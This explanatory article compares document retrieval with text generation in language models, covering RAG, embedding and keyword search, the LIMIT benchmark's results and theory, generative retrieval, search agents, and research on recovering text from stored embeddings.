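# Searching documents with language models compared with generating text

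## Finding existing text and writing new text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help someone with a question and a collection of documents in two ways. They can help with retrieval, which means selecting and ranking existing documents or passages in response to a query, or they can write new text, which is called generation. Both can start from the same search box and end in a paragraph that answers the question, so they are easy to confuse. Generated text doesn't come with the author and location that a retrieved paragraph has, unless someone adds them.

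A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a government study of how AI developers use copyrighted works, gives an example from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where the likely next word after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" is "foolishness". To generate text, a system picks a probable token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities come from training. A developer feeds the model a large body of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the right token becomes a little more probable. Once training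 ends, the model can run without the training text.

A language model used for retrieval usually converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A search system computes an embedding for every passage in the collection and stores them in an index, which it searches when a query arrives. It then computes an embedding for the query and returns the passages with the closest embeddings. This method is called semantic search, whereas keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula named BM25. Many systems combine the two.

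Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, retrieves existing text and gives it to a model that writes new text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about a hundred words, retrieved a handful for each question, and fed each passage together with the question into a text-generating model. If x is the question, z the retrieved passage and y the generated answer, a search system outputs z, while a retrieval-augmented model takes z as input. A model working alone outputs y with probability p(y | x), and a retrieval-augmented one with probability p(y | x, z), which Lewis and colleagues averaged over several passages. Commercial assistants now do this with web pages. In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office, the assistant Claude answers a question about the 2024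 Emmy awards by writing search queries, retrieving the full text of the top results and writing from them.

### One question, three documents, five outputs

Take an invented town with three documents in its archive. The council minutes for March 1962 contain the sentence "The council closed Alder Bridge on 3 March after the engineer reported cracks in the north pier." A short history of the town has "The flood of January 1962 was the worst in sixty years." A ferry timetable lists crossings every half hour from April to September. Somebody asks why Alder Bridge closed. A system could respond in any of these ways:

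1. A link: the title "Council minutes, March 1962", which opens the document.
2. An excerpt: the sentence about the closure, word for word, under the title of the minutes.
3. An answer copied out of a document: "cracks in the north pier", with the title beside it.
4. A written answer with citations: "The January flood cracked a pier, and the council closed the bridge in March 1962 (Minutes; Short History)."
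5. A written answer with no source consulted: "Alder Bridge closed in 1962 over safety concerns."

| Output | What the reader can check | Where copies of the minutes may exist | After the archive deletes the minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The whole document, by reading it | Archive, index | The link disappears once the index drops its entry |
| Excerpt | The wording, and whether the surrounding text changes its sense | Archive, index, and one sentence on the screen | The excerpt disappears with the index entry |
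| Copied answer | The wording, and whether the phrase really answers the question | Archive, index, and a few words on the screen | The system returns a phrase from another document, or nothing |
| Written answer with citations | Each claim, against each cited passage | Archive, index, the model's input, sometimes a saved chat, and any wording that survives in the answer | The system can no longer retrieve the minutes, but the model may still output their content if it trained on them |
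| Written answer, no source | Nothing in the answer itself; the reader has to start a search | The training data if the developer kept it, possibly the parameters, and any matching words in the answer | Nothing changes |

The written answer with citations mistakenly connects the flood with the cracks. Both cited documents exist and are relevant, but the connection is in neither of them. The model added it while writing, and a reader will notice only by opening both documents and looking for it. An excerpt needs much less checking because its words are the source's own, so the reader only has to check whether the surrounding context changes their meaning.

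*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines this difference in terms of a sentence, u, and the quotes it cites, Q. In an extractive output, u is the quote. A quoted answer joins several quotes with a few words. In a paraphrase, Q and u carry the same information, so each implies the other. In an entailed answer, Q implies u, but u may leave out some of the information in Q. In an abstractive answer, u may also contain claims that Q does not support. The sentence about the flood is abstractive. Uncited chatbot prose is the extreme case, with Q empty.

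They then had people judge seven systems on four kinds of question, including web searches and medical advice. As the answers became more abstractive, people rated them up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. The versions they built themselves all used the same source quotes for each question, so poorer sources probably don't explain the extra time. The writing model was GPT-4, which is now long out of date. A better model would presumably make fewer mistakes like the one about the flood, but readers would still have to compare a rewritten sentence with its source to know whether it was accurate.

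Systems that answer questions by copying existing text are older than chatbots. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) gives the example of Google's "featured snippets", for which the search engine finds a relevant paragraph and highlights the part that answers the question. The paper also warns against treating copying and writing as strictly separate, because a generative model can store short, frequent snippets of text and output them verbatim. A generated answer may therefore contain copied text even if it has no quotation marks.

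In the United Nations University's *Is Generative AI a New Frontier in Digital Interaction* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala compares a search engine to a librarian and generative AI to a storyteller. He asked a well-known chatbot to name famous members of his own ethnic group, the Venda of South Africa. The answer included Frank Chikane, who is not Venda, and left out President Cyril Ramaphosa on the false ground that he only speaks the language. It was written as finished prose and cited no sources. Marwala reports a single test of one unnamed chatbot, which can't show how often such errors happen. His comparison also describes ways of using a model better than it describes products, because many assistants could already search the web when he wrote, and the same chatbot may consult sources for one question and not for the next.

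### What deletion changes

If a council withdraws its minutes and the archive deletes them, a search operator can easily correct the results by removing the index entry, which also removes the link, the excerpt and any phrase copied from the minutes. The deletion doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already trained on the minutes, so the model may still output what it learned from them.

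Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, designed a system around this asymmetry. They trained a model only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate datastore that the system consults only while it is running. If an owner asks for removal, the operator deletes the text from the datastore. This guarantees that the text won't contribute to any later prediction, provided it was not also in the training data, which is hard to remove or even trace once training is over.

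The separation reduces quality, by an amount that depends on how the system uses the datastore. Min and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text, where lower is better. On eight kinds of text from outside the permissive training data, their model averaged 19.0 without the datastore, while a comparable model with ordinary training data averaged 11.3. Letting the stored text directly alter the next-token probabilities lowered the score to 12.0, closing about 90% of the gap. Placing retrieved passages in the model's input, as RAG does, lowered it only to 16.9. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

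Lewis and colleagues tested how much their RAG system's answers depended on the documents it searched. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from Wikipedia as it stood on each date, and asked the system who held each office. With the index from the matching year, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the 2018 index it still named 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index 4% of the 2018 leaders. They did not retrain the model between runs, so changing the documents was enough to change most of the answers.

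The remaining 12% could have come from the parameters or from former leaders' names that were still in the newer Wikipedia, and the percentages alone can't distinguish between the two. There is clearer evidence from a standard set of search questions, where the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy from passages would have scored zero on these. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) tests whether answers come from the passages or the parameters by planting a false answer, such as "Milan", in the retrieved text. The model sometimes outputs the planted answer, which it copied from the passage, and sometimes the usual answer, which came from its parameters. A list of citations under a generated answer therefore doesn't prove that every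 sentence depends on the cited documents.

Newer designs still face the trade-off. According to *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), retrieval keeps facts explicit and easy to update but adds delay, longer inputs and storage, while changing facts held in parameters requires retraining or rebuilding part of the system. Its design keeps a small store of written facts only for material that may need to change.

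### Credit and copying

Attribution means naming the source of a statement or passage so that a reader can check it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two senses of the word in machine learning. A corroborative source supports the statement. The usual test is to put "According to" and the source's name before the statement and ask whether the result is true. For example, "According to the council minutes, the engineer reported cracks" passes, but "According to the short history, the flood cracked the pier" fails. A contributive source is a training document that influenced the model to produce the output.

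With a link or an excerpt, the distinction hardly matters, because the document that supports the words is also their source. With generated text, a system can write a sentence first and look for a supporting passage afterwards, so the cited passage may fully support the sentence even though it played no part in the writing. Someone checking a fact needs a corroborative citation, which identifies a document that supports the claim. An author who wants credit for work that went into a model needs a contributive one, which identifies the sources that shaped the text, and an ordinary citation does not provide that information.

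Reproduction means copying all or part of a text. It can occur during collection, training, indexing and output. Someone usually has to download documents before anyone can search them or train on them, and developers make further copies when they convert, filter and move the files. Training makes more copies. The U.S. Copyright Office counts the transfer to fast storage and the brief copies that pass through the machine in batches. It also counts the parameters themselves when a model has memorised training data, meaning that it can output passages of that data from its parameters alone. Some AI companies dispute this last point; Google told the Office that the model contains no copy of the training data. The Office considers that this depends on the model and the work, and that parameters count as a copy only where they retain a substantial amount of protected expression.

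Indexing makes copies even if the system never generates text, since an index may hold the full text alongside word lists and embeddings. A RAG system may instead copy a page by fetching it when the user asks a question, and a product that saves conversations may keep that copy after the page is gone. The output may also contain copies, and these are the only ones the reader sees. An excerpt reproduces a passage openly and names its source, while generated text may reproduce one without any sign that it is copied. In the United States, whether any of these copies is unlawful often depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

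Search tools and chatbots can both depend on trained models and indexes. A semantic search engine shows excerpts, but it needs a trained embedding model. A chatbot with web access relies on an index as well as its own training.

### One model for both uses

The same model can be used for both searching and writing. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a model called GritLM to produce either an embedding or text, depending on the instruction. To produce an embedding, it processes the whole input at once and averages the resulting numbers. To produce text, it predicts each token from the ones before. The smaller of their two models averaged 66.8 on a set of 56 embedding tasks, level with a version trained only for embeddings, and 55.5 on writing and reasoning tasks, against 55.2 for a version trained only to generate. The generation-only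 version averaged 41.2 on the embedding tasks, so training for both was necessary. When a model has had both kinds of training, knowing that a company runs it reveals little about what the company uses it for. The U.S. Copyright Office makes a similar observation about commercial models, which developers advertise for extracting keywords and sorting customer-support tickets as well as for writing rap lyrics.

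Muennighoff and colleagues also used GritLM's text generation to improve its search results. They gave it the ten best passages for a query and had it write out a better order, which raised the average retrieval score slightly, from 57.4 to 57.9. The model generated this ranking token by token, but every passage that a user of such a system would read already existed in the collection.

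## How embedding search ranks documents and where the LIMIT test shows it fails

Semantic search can cover billions of passages because an operator embeds the collection once, and each query then needs just one new embedding and a lookup.

### From a document to a ranked list

The search system first splits documents because every embedding model has a maximum input length. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the model discards any text beyond that limit without warning, so with a limit of 512 tokens, the embedding reflects only the first few hundred words of a longer document. In *LEMUR* (2026), which tests search over legislation in several languages, about 8–15% of the documents were too long, and truncation removed roughly 40–50% of their tokens.

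Operators can avoid this by cutting documents into chunks and embedding each chunk separately, but then a few long documents can dominate the index. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) describes a working system with 1,128 documents on roads and transport. The system's 22 traffic and crash reports make up 1.9% of the documents but 34.8% of the chunks.

The encoder, the language model that computes the embeddings, usually outputs between several hundred and about 4,000 numbers for each chunk. This count is the embedding's dimension. Researchers can sometimes recover much of a chunk's original wording from these numbers.

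An encoder needs training before it places a question near the passage that answers it. Developers use contrastive training, which starts from pairs of queries and passages that match. For each query q, the training program computes a similarity s to the matching passage d⁺ and to a set of non-matching passages. It then adjusts the encoder's parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

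The sum covers the matching passage and all the non-matching ones. The temperature τ, a constant, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the fraction. Suppose τ is 0.1, the matching passage has a similarity of 0.8, and two others have 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the passage with 0.6 had 0.8 instead, the fraction would drop to 0.50 and the loss would rise to 0.69.

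The non-matching passages, or negatives, often come from the other pairs in the same training batch, since comparing each query with the whole collection at every step would take too much computation. Some developers add "hard" negatives, wrong passages that resemble the right one. In *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more negatives improved a standard model but that hard ones could harm it. When hard negatives made up half of the batch, the share of queries with a correct first result fell from 52.4% to 39.5%. A model learns what counts as similar from its training pairs, so one trained on web questions may do badly on a different kind of match.

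The similarity is normally cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of the numbers at each position. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Most systems scale every embedding to length one in advance, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length one and score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

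Comparing a query with every stored embedding is slow in a large collection, so search engines use approximate nearest-neighbour lookup. The transport archive uses HNSW, a common type of index for this, which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. A lookup starts at one embedding and keeps moving to a neighbour closer to the query until no neighbour is closer. It checks only a small part of the collection and occasionally misses the closest passage.

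### Keyword search, rerankers and multi-vector models

BM25 needs no trained model. A document's score is the sum, over each word t in the query, of

idf(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length(d) / average length))

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in document d, and idf(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The score levels off as a word repeats, so the tenth occurrence adds less than the second. The length term keeps long documents from ranking higher merely because they contain more words, and the operator chooses the constants k₁ and b. A search for "Alder Bridge" finds the council minutes, but a search for "Why can't anyone drive across the river?" doesn't, because it shares no informative word with them.

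A reranker processes the query and a document together and outputs one relevance score, so it can compare them word by word. It has to run once per document for each query, which is too slow for a whole collection, so search systems give it only the top results of a faster method. The reranker can move a good document from 40th place to first, but it can't recover a document that the faster method missed.

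Multi-vector models are a compromise between the two designs. They store one embedding per token instead of one per passage. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, give the usual score, for a query with L tokens:

score(q, d) = (1/L) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

For each query token, the system finds the most similar document token, then averages these similarity scores. The index is larger and scoring is slower, but a single word deep inside a long passage can still produce a strong match.

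### Sets of documents that no query can return

If each document in the invented town archive has an embedding of one number, the council minutes could be 1, the short history 2 and the ferry timetable 3. The query is also one number, and a document's score is the query multiplied by the document's number. A query of 1 gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, so the timetable comes first and the history second. A query of −1 gives −1, −2 and −3, so the minutes come first and the history second. Every positive query produces the same order as 1, every negative query produces the same order as −1, and a query of zero gives a three-way tie.

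Suppose someone asks how people crossed the river after the bridge closed. The answer requires both the minutes, at 1, and the timetable, at 3, but no query returns those two documents as the top two. No query can rank the history first either. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls such items "hidden documents".

Adding a second number to each embedding, the square of the first, solves the problem. The embeddings become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The query (−4, 1) then gives scores of −3, −4 and −3, so the minutes and the timetable tie for the highest score.

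Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general limit of this kind. Suppose a collection has n documents with embeddings of length one, and every possible set of k documents must have a query that returns it. Each document in the set must also score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is the margin. The dimension d then has to satisfy

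d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof works because queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points fit on a sphere at that spacing. With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, returning every pair requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 requires 425, and every set of 1,000 requires 3,296. Most web-scale systems store fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096.

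Weller and colleagues also measured how many documents embeddings of a given size can support, without using any text. They adjusted the embeddings directly until each pair of documents had a query that returned it, and added documents until this failed. It failed at 36 documents with 10 dimensions and at 626 with 45. A curve fitted to their results gives about 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096, but this is a long extrapolation, since 4,096 dimensions is about 90 times the most they tested.

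### The LIMIT test

The LIMIT dataset tests real models on 50,000 short documents, each listing just under 50 things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?". Each query has exactly two correct documents, and all the correct documents come from the same set of 46. That is the smallest number that forms enough pairs (1,035) to give each query a different one. A small version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

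The single-vector models, which produce one embedding per text, included GritLM, which was trained both to search and to write. The scores measure recall at k, the percentage of correct documents that appear among the first k results.

| System | Dimension | Recall at 2 | Recall at 100 | Recall at 2, small version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
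| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Multi-vector | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | Keyword search | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

These scores are very low for questions that anyone could answer by searching the text for "quokkas". Weller and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, all 46 documents of the small version to read and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly.

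BM25 does so well partly because the queries repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3, and ended up below the scores of most of the single-vector models.

Newer single-vector models do little better. Mixedbread's *Beyond the Limit*, a 2026 product announcement from a search company, reports recall at 100 of 5% to 9% for four commercial models, including Google's Gemini Embedding 2, and 98% for the company's own multi-vector model. Mixedbread has an interest in this comparison, but the low scores are in line with those of Weller and colleagues.

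### Why the models fail

Weller and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the number of dimensions in the embeddings. Recall generally rises with the number of dimensions, and Promptriever's recall at 100 climbs from 0.1% at 32 dimensions to 18.9% at 4,096. But some of their results count against this explanation. Recall at 100 ranges from 4.8% to 18.9% among the four models with 4,096 dimensions, and in the experiment without language, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version of the test.

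In reply, *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) showed that five dimensions are enough for the whole of LIMIT. The construction extends the trick with the squares by numbering the documents and giving document j the embedding (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). The query supplies the coefficients of a polynomial, which can be positive at the two correct documents and negative at all the others. For k correct documents, the method needs 2k + 1 dimensions, however large the collection is.

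No real system could use those embeddings, because the scores of right and wrong documents are almost identical. For five dimensions and 50,000 documents, a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰, far below the precision of ordinary stored embeddings. Bangachev and colleagues showed that the widest possible margin requires a dimension proportional to k · log(n/k), which for pairs only about triples between a thousand documents and a billion. They also found that another loss function could fit the same sets into far fewer dimensions than the contrastive loss, so the ceilings that Weller and colleagues extrapolated partly reflect the loss function used in training.

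Since the embeddings have enough room, the failure must have another cause. To find it, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document embeddings of two models fixed and used the known answers to compute the best possible embedding for each LIMIT query. These query embeddings achieved perfect recall. The models' own query embeddings found 0.2% and 1.5% of the correct documents. After training on 700 of the queries, the models found 4.5% and 6.8% of the correct documents for the other 300. On most of the study's 20 datasets, the best possible query embeddings exceeded 95% recall, while trained models rarely reached 50%.

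So the stored embeddings are good enough, but the models fail to place a question at the right point among them. Better training might fix this, but Wikum and colleagues prove that such training can be extremely hard. In their contrived task, a small network could produce perfect query embeddings, yet any learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. A method that uses individual examples solves the same task easily.

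Studies disagree about how much training on similar data helps. In Weller and colleagues' test, it raised recall at 10 to 2.8% at most, while S and colleagues report an increase from about 1% to 40%. Much of that increase may come from the model learning to rank first the only 46 documents that are ever correct, since recall at 50 reached 100%. Choosing ten of those 46 at random would already give 22%. But training on another dataset of the same type gave a similar 39%, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The training also made ordinary search worse, cutting recall at 100 on a standard set of web queries from 63% to 38%. A multi-vector model reached 100% on LIMIT and lost only about one percentage point on the web queries.

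S and colleagues also suggest that long lists are difficult because a single embedding has to represent all the items at once. In their simplified model, with n items per document and d dimensions, the chance that a wrong document outscores a right one shrinks like exp(−c·d/n), where c is a constant. With multi-vector embeddings it shrinks like exp(−c·d/log n), which is much faster. More documents also mean more chances for a wrong one to score highly. Promptriever's recall at 2 is 54.3% with 46 documents and 3.0% with 50,000. Adding a million web passages to a more ordinary collection, a set of scientific abstracts, also lowered recall at 10 by roughly 20%.

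The failure on LIMIT is real, but the theorem that inspired the test probably doesn't explain it. Dimension matters more in other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues studied queries with several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". They proved that for some such tasks a single-vector embedding needs a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of multi-vector embeddings grows only polynomially. On their shopping test, ANDOR, multi-vector models scored about twice as high as single-vector ones, even after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The gap remained in a model they trained to produce both kinds of embedding.

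Multi-vector models don't always outperform single-vector ones. On BRIGHT, a set of harder questions whose relevant documents often share few words with the query, the multi-vector model that Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned averaged about 18% recall on new queries, while a much larger single-vector model averaged 24.5%.

### What a failed search looks like

When a model fails on "Who likes Quokkas?", the search engine ranks profiles of people who don't like quokkas first. These profiles are real documents, and their text appears exactly as it does in the collection. A user can check a profile for quokkas and reject it within seconds if it doesn't mention them.

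A missing document is hard to notice because nothing in the results points to it. Embedding search can also hide the gap, since some passage is always nearest to the query, even when the collection contains no answer. BM25 at least returns nothing when no document contains any of the query's words. A historian who takes a full page of results as proof that the archive has nothing else relevant could reach a false conclusion even if everything they read was true. Some of these misses are predictable. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) uses small classifiers to predict "blind spots", which are entities that off-the-shelf search models fail to retrieve.

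If a text-generating model receives the search results, a missing document can lead it to invent text, because it may write an answer even when no retrieved passage contains one. The RAG system of Lewis and colleagues wrote answers in such cases.

### Models that write identifiers

In generative retrieval, a language model writes a document's identifier token by token, and the system looks up that document. The Differentiable Search Index, an early example from 2022, trained a model to output identifiers directly from queries, so the model's parameters replaced the index. This is technically generation, but the user receives an existing document.

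Zhang and colleagues describe a safeguard for language models that find documents by generating their identifiers. A tree of all valid identifiers restricts the model at each step to tokens that continue one of them. Every finished identifier then belongs to a real document, and the possible errors are the same as in embedding search. Without the restriction, the model could write an identifier that matches no document. If identifiers are numbers, the lookup then fails and the user gets no document. If they are titles, the model could write a plausible title for a document that doesn't exist, and a product that displayed it without looking it up would show invented text.

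Deletion is less clean than in an ordinary index, because removing a document's identifier from the tree leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Bracher and Vakulenko (2026), in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, tested two later designs, SEAL and MINDER, on LIMIT. SEAL uses short strings from the documents as identifiers. A full-text index restricts the model to strings that occur in the collection, and SEAL ranks documents by the generated strings they contain. MINDER can also use machine-written questions as identifiers, so its index may contain invented text even though its results don't. Without training on LIMIT, the best version of SEAL reached a recall at 2 of 91.7%, above BM25. MINDER reached 95.8%, and 98.8% when its stored questions had the same form as the test queries.

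When Bracher and Vakulenko added documents that shared words with the correct ones but had a different meaning, recall at 2 fell sharply, to 51% for generative retrieval and 21% for BM25. The generative models wrote strings that occurred in both the right and the wrong documents, so the strings didn't distinguish them.

### Agents that search

An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes a search query, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can get around some of the limits on a single query. In the archive with one-number embeddings, a query of −1 ranks the minutes first and a query of 1 ranks the timetable first, so two searches find the pair that no single search could return. This wouldn't help with LIMIT, where each query already names only one thing.

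Mixedbread reports testing an agent on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions, many of which require dozens of searches. It changed only the search tool between runs. The agent answered 53.1% of the questions correctly with BM25, 61.6% with a single-vector model from Voyage, and 64.8% with Mixedbread's own model. On LIMIT, BM25 had a recall at 100 of 94% and Voyage's model 9%, so a tool's LIMIT score is a poor guide to how useful it will be to an agent.

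An agent's searches still return existing documents, though a badly written query can return the wrong ones. An agent that returns only the documents it found can therefore fail in the same ways as a search engine. Most agents also write an answer at the end, which can contain claims that none of the documents support.

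## Recovering the original text from a search index's embeddings

Embedding inversion means reconstructing text from its embedding. How much text someone could recover this way affects whether an index of embeddings is safer to share or keep than the documents themselves, and whether it counts as a copy of them. An operator may think the index is safer because nobody can read an embedding directly.

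### Room for the text

OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which many search systems have used, outputs 1,536 numbers for each text. At four bytes each, they take up 6,144 bytes. A token is about four characters long, according to *RAG-Systeme* (2025), a slide deck from ULD, a German data protection authority. At that length, 32 tokens of English take up about 130 bytes. The embedding is almost 50 times that size, so it has ample room to store the text.

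A search encoder may not preserve a text's wording, even if the embedding has room for it. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) shows that one vector can hold up to 1,568 tokens, but the researchers adjusted the vector's numbers specifically so that a language model could reproduce the text. Developers train search encoders to place questions near their answers, and an encoder could do that well while losing the exact words.

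### Guessing and correcting

Early attacks recovered some of the words but not their order. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) cites one from 2020 that recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence.

The first method to recover whole passages reliably was Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested on two popular embedding models. They imagined a company that keeps its documents on its own computers and sends only the embeddings to a hosted search service. To read the documents, the service would have to find the text x whose embedding φ(x) is most similar to a stored embedding e:

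x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody could try every possible text, so Vec2Text starts with a guess and improves it:

1. A language model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, writes a guess from the stored embedding.
2. The original embedding model computes the embedding of that guess.
3. A second language model takes in both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
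4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 50 times. The most thorough version keeps several candidates in each round and continues with the closest ones.

The attacker has to be able to submit text to the embedding model but doesn't need its parameters. In one example, the hidden text is a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess has his name right but his birth date and birthplace wrong, with a similarity of 0.85. The second reaches 0.99 but still has the wrong day and town. The fourth matches the original exactly. An unfinished reconstruction can therefore contain invented details, like any other generated text, even at a similarity of 0.99.

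Morris and colleagues report these results for the most thorough version. Word overlap is a score out of 100 that ignores word order.

| Embedding model | Text | Length in tokens | Exact recovery | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 | 8.0% | 84 |

The first guess matters little. In a simpler version with 20 rounds of correction, the method recovered 50.0% of the Wikipedia passages starting from random tokens and 51.6% starting from the model's own guess. Feedback from the embedding model matters far more. After 50 rounds, the method recovered 52.0% of passages with this feedback and 4.2% without it.

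Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main tests with the published models and got 94% for the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% for the 81-token web passages. They also tried leaked passwords, which a language model can't easily guess from context. Vec2Text recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings. The successes are hard to explain unless ada-002 embeddings preserve some of the spelling.

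### Longer passages and newer models

The attack's main weakness is longer text. For ada-002, exact recovery fell from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% at 81 tokens, although the attack still recovered most of the words. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, the word overlap score was only about 52. Morris and colleagues didn't test anything longer, and search systems often embed chunks of several hundred tokens. More rounds and more candidates kept improving their results, so exact recovery could exceed 8%, but there is little evidence that anyone could recover a typical chunk word for word.

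The attacker also needs an inversion model suited to the length of the text. Seputis and colleagues tested the publicly available model for ada-002, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts. The unpublished version for short texts had recovered 60.9%.

Newer commercial embeddings are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages from the OpenAI embeddings. The rates for Mistral were 31.6%, 18.5% and 9.9%. Many health prompts start with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to reconstruct.

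The attack behind these rates was much weaker than the one that reached 92% in 2023, with at most five rounds and one candidate per round. It recovered only 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, the model used for the 2023 result. In every category, it recovered more exact text from the newer OpenAI model than from GTR-base. The inversion model for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours to train on five graphics processors, which many companies and university groups could afford.

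Multi-vector indexes might reveal even more because they store one embedding per token, which keeps much more data about each passage. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* develops an attack on a related type of index that stores several embeddings for each page image.

### Names and topics

An inexact reconstruction may be enough for an attacker. Morris and colleagues also inverted embeddings of hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. Other researchers had replaced the patients' details in these notes with invented names. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. In one note, it changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson" but kept the fact that the infant was still on a breathing tube.

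All of these attacks need access to the embedding model. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement with vec2vec, a method that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker can use. It needs no text that both models have embedded. Different models represent the same sentence with very different numbers, but the similarities between sentences follow much the same pattern in each model, and vec2vec learns to match these patterns.

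Training aims to make the translated embeddings hard for a second network to distinguish from the known model's real output. It also aims to make an embedding translated there and back return to where it started, and to preserve the similarities between pairs of texts. With a million embeddings from each model, the translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any of about 8,000 others in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of text models. In one test, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model were almost enough, but with 10,000 the method mostly failed. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same alignment with simpler, linear transformations.

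Translating embeddings loses a lot of detail. Jha and colleagues ran an inversion method on the translated embeddings of 50 company emails and asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, whether each result revealed anything about the original. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the results did, but a result counted even if it revealed little. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as an upcoming "expense statement" with a garbled date. For medical records, they ranked 2,673 disease descriptions by similarity to each translated embedding. When the two models had different underlying architectures, at least one of the top ten descriptions was correct for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation and 76–100% for someone who had the original embedding model. Hiding which model produced an index therefore makes an attack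 much less accurate, but an attacker can still recover some information.

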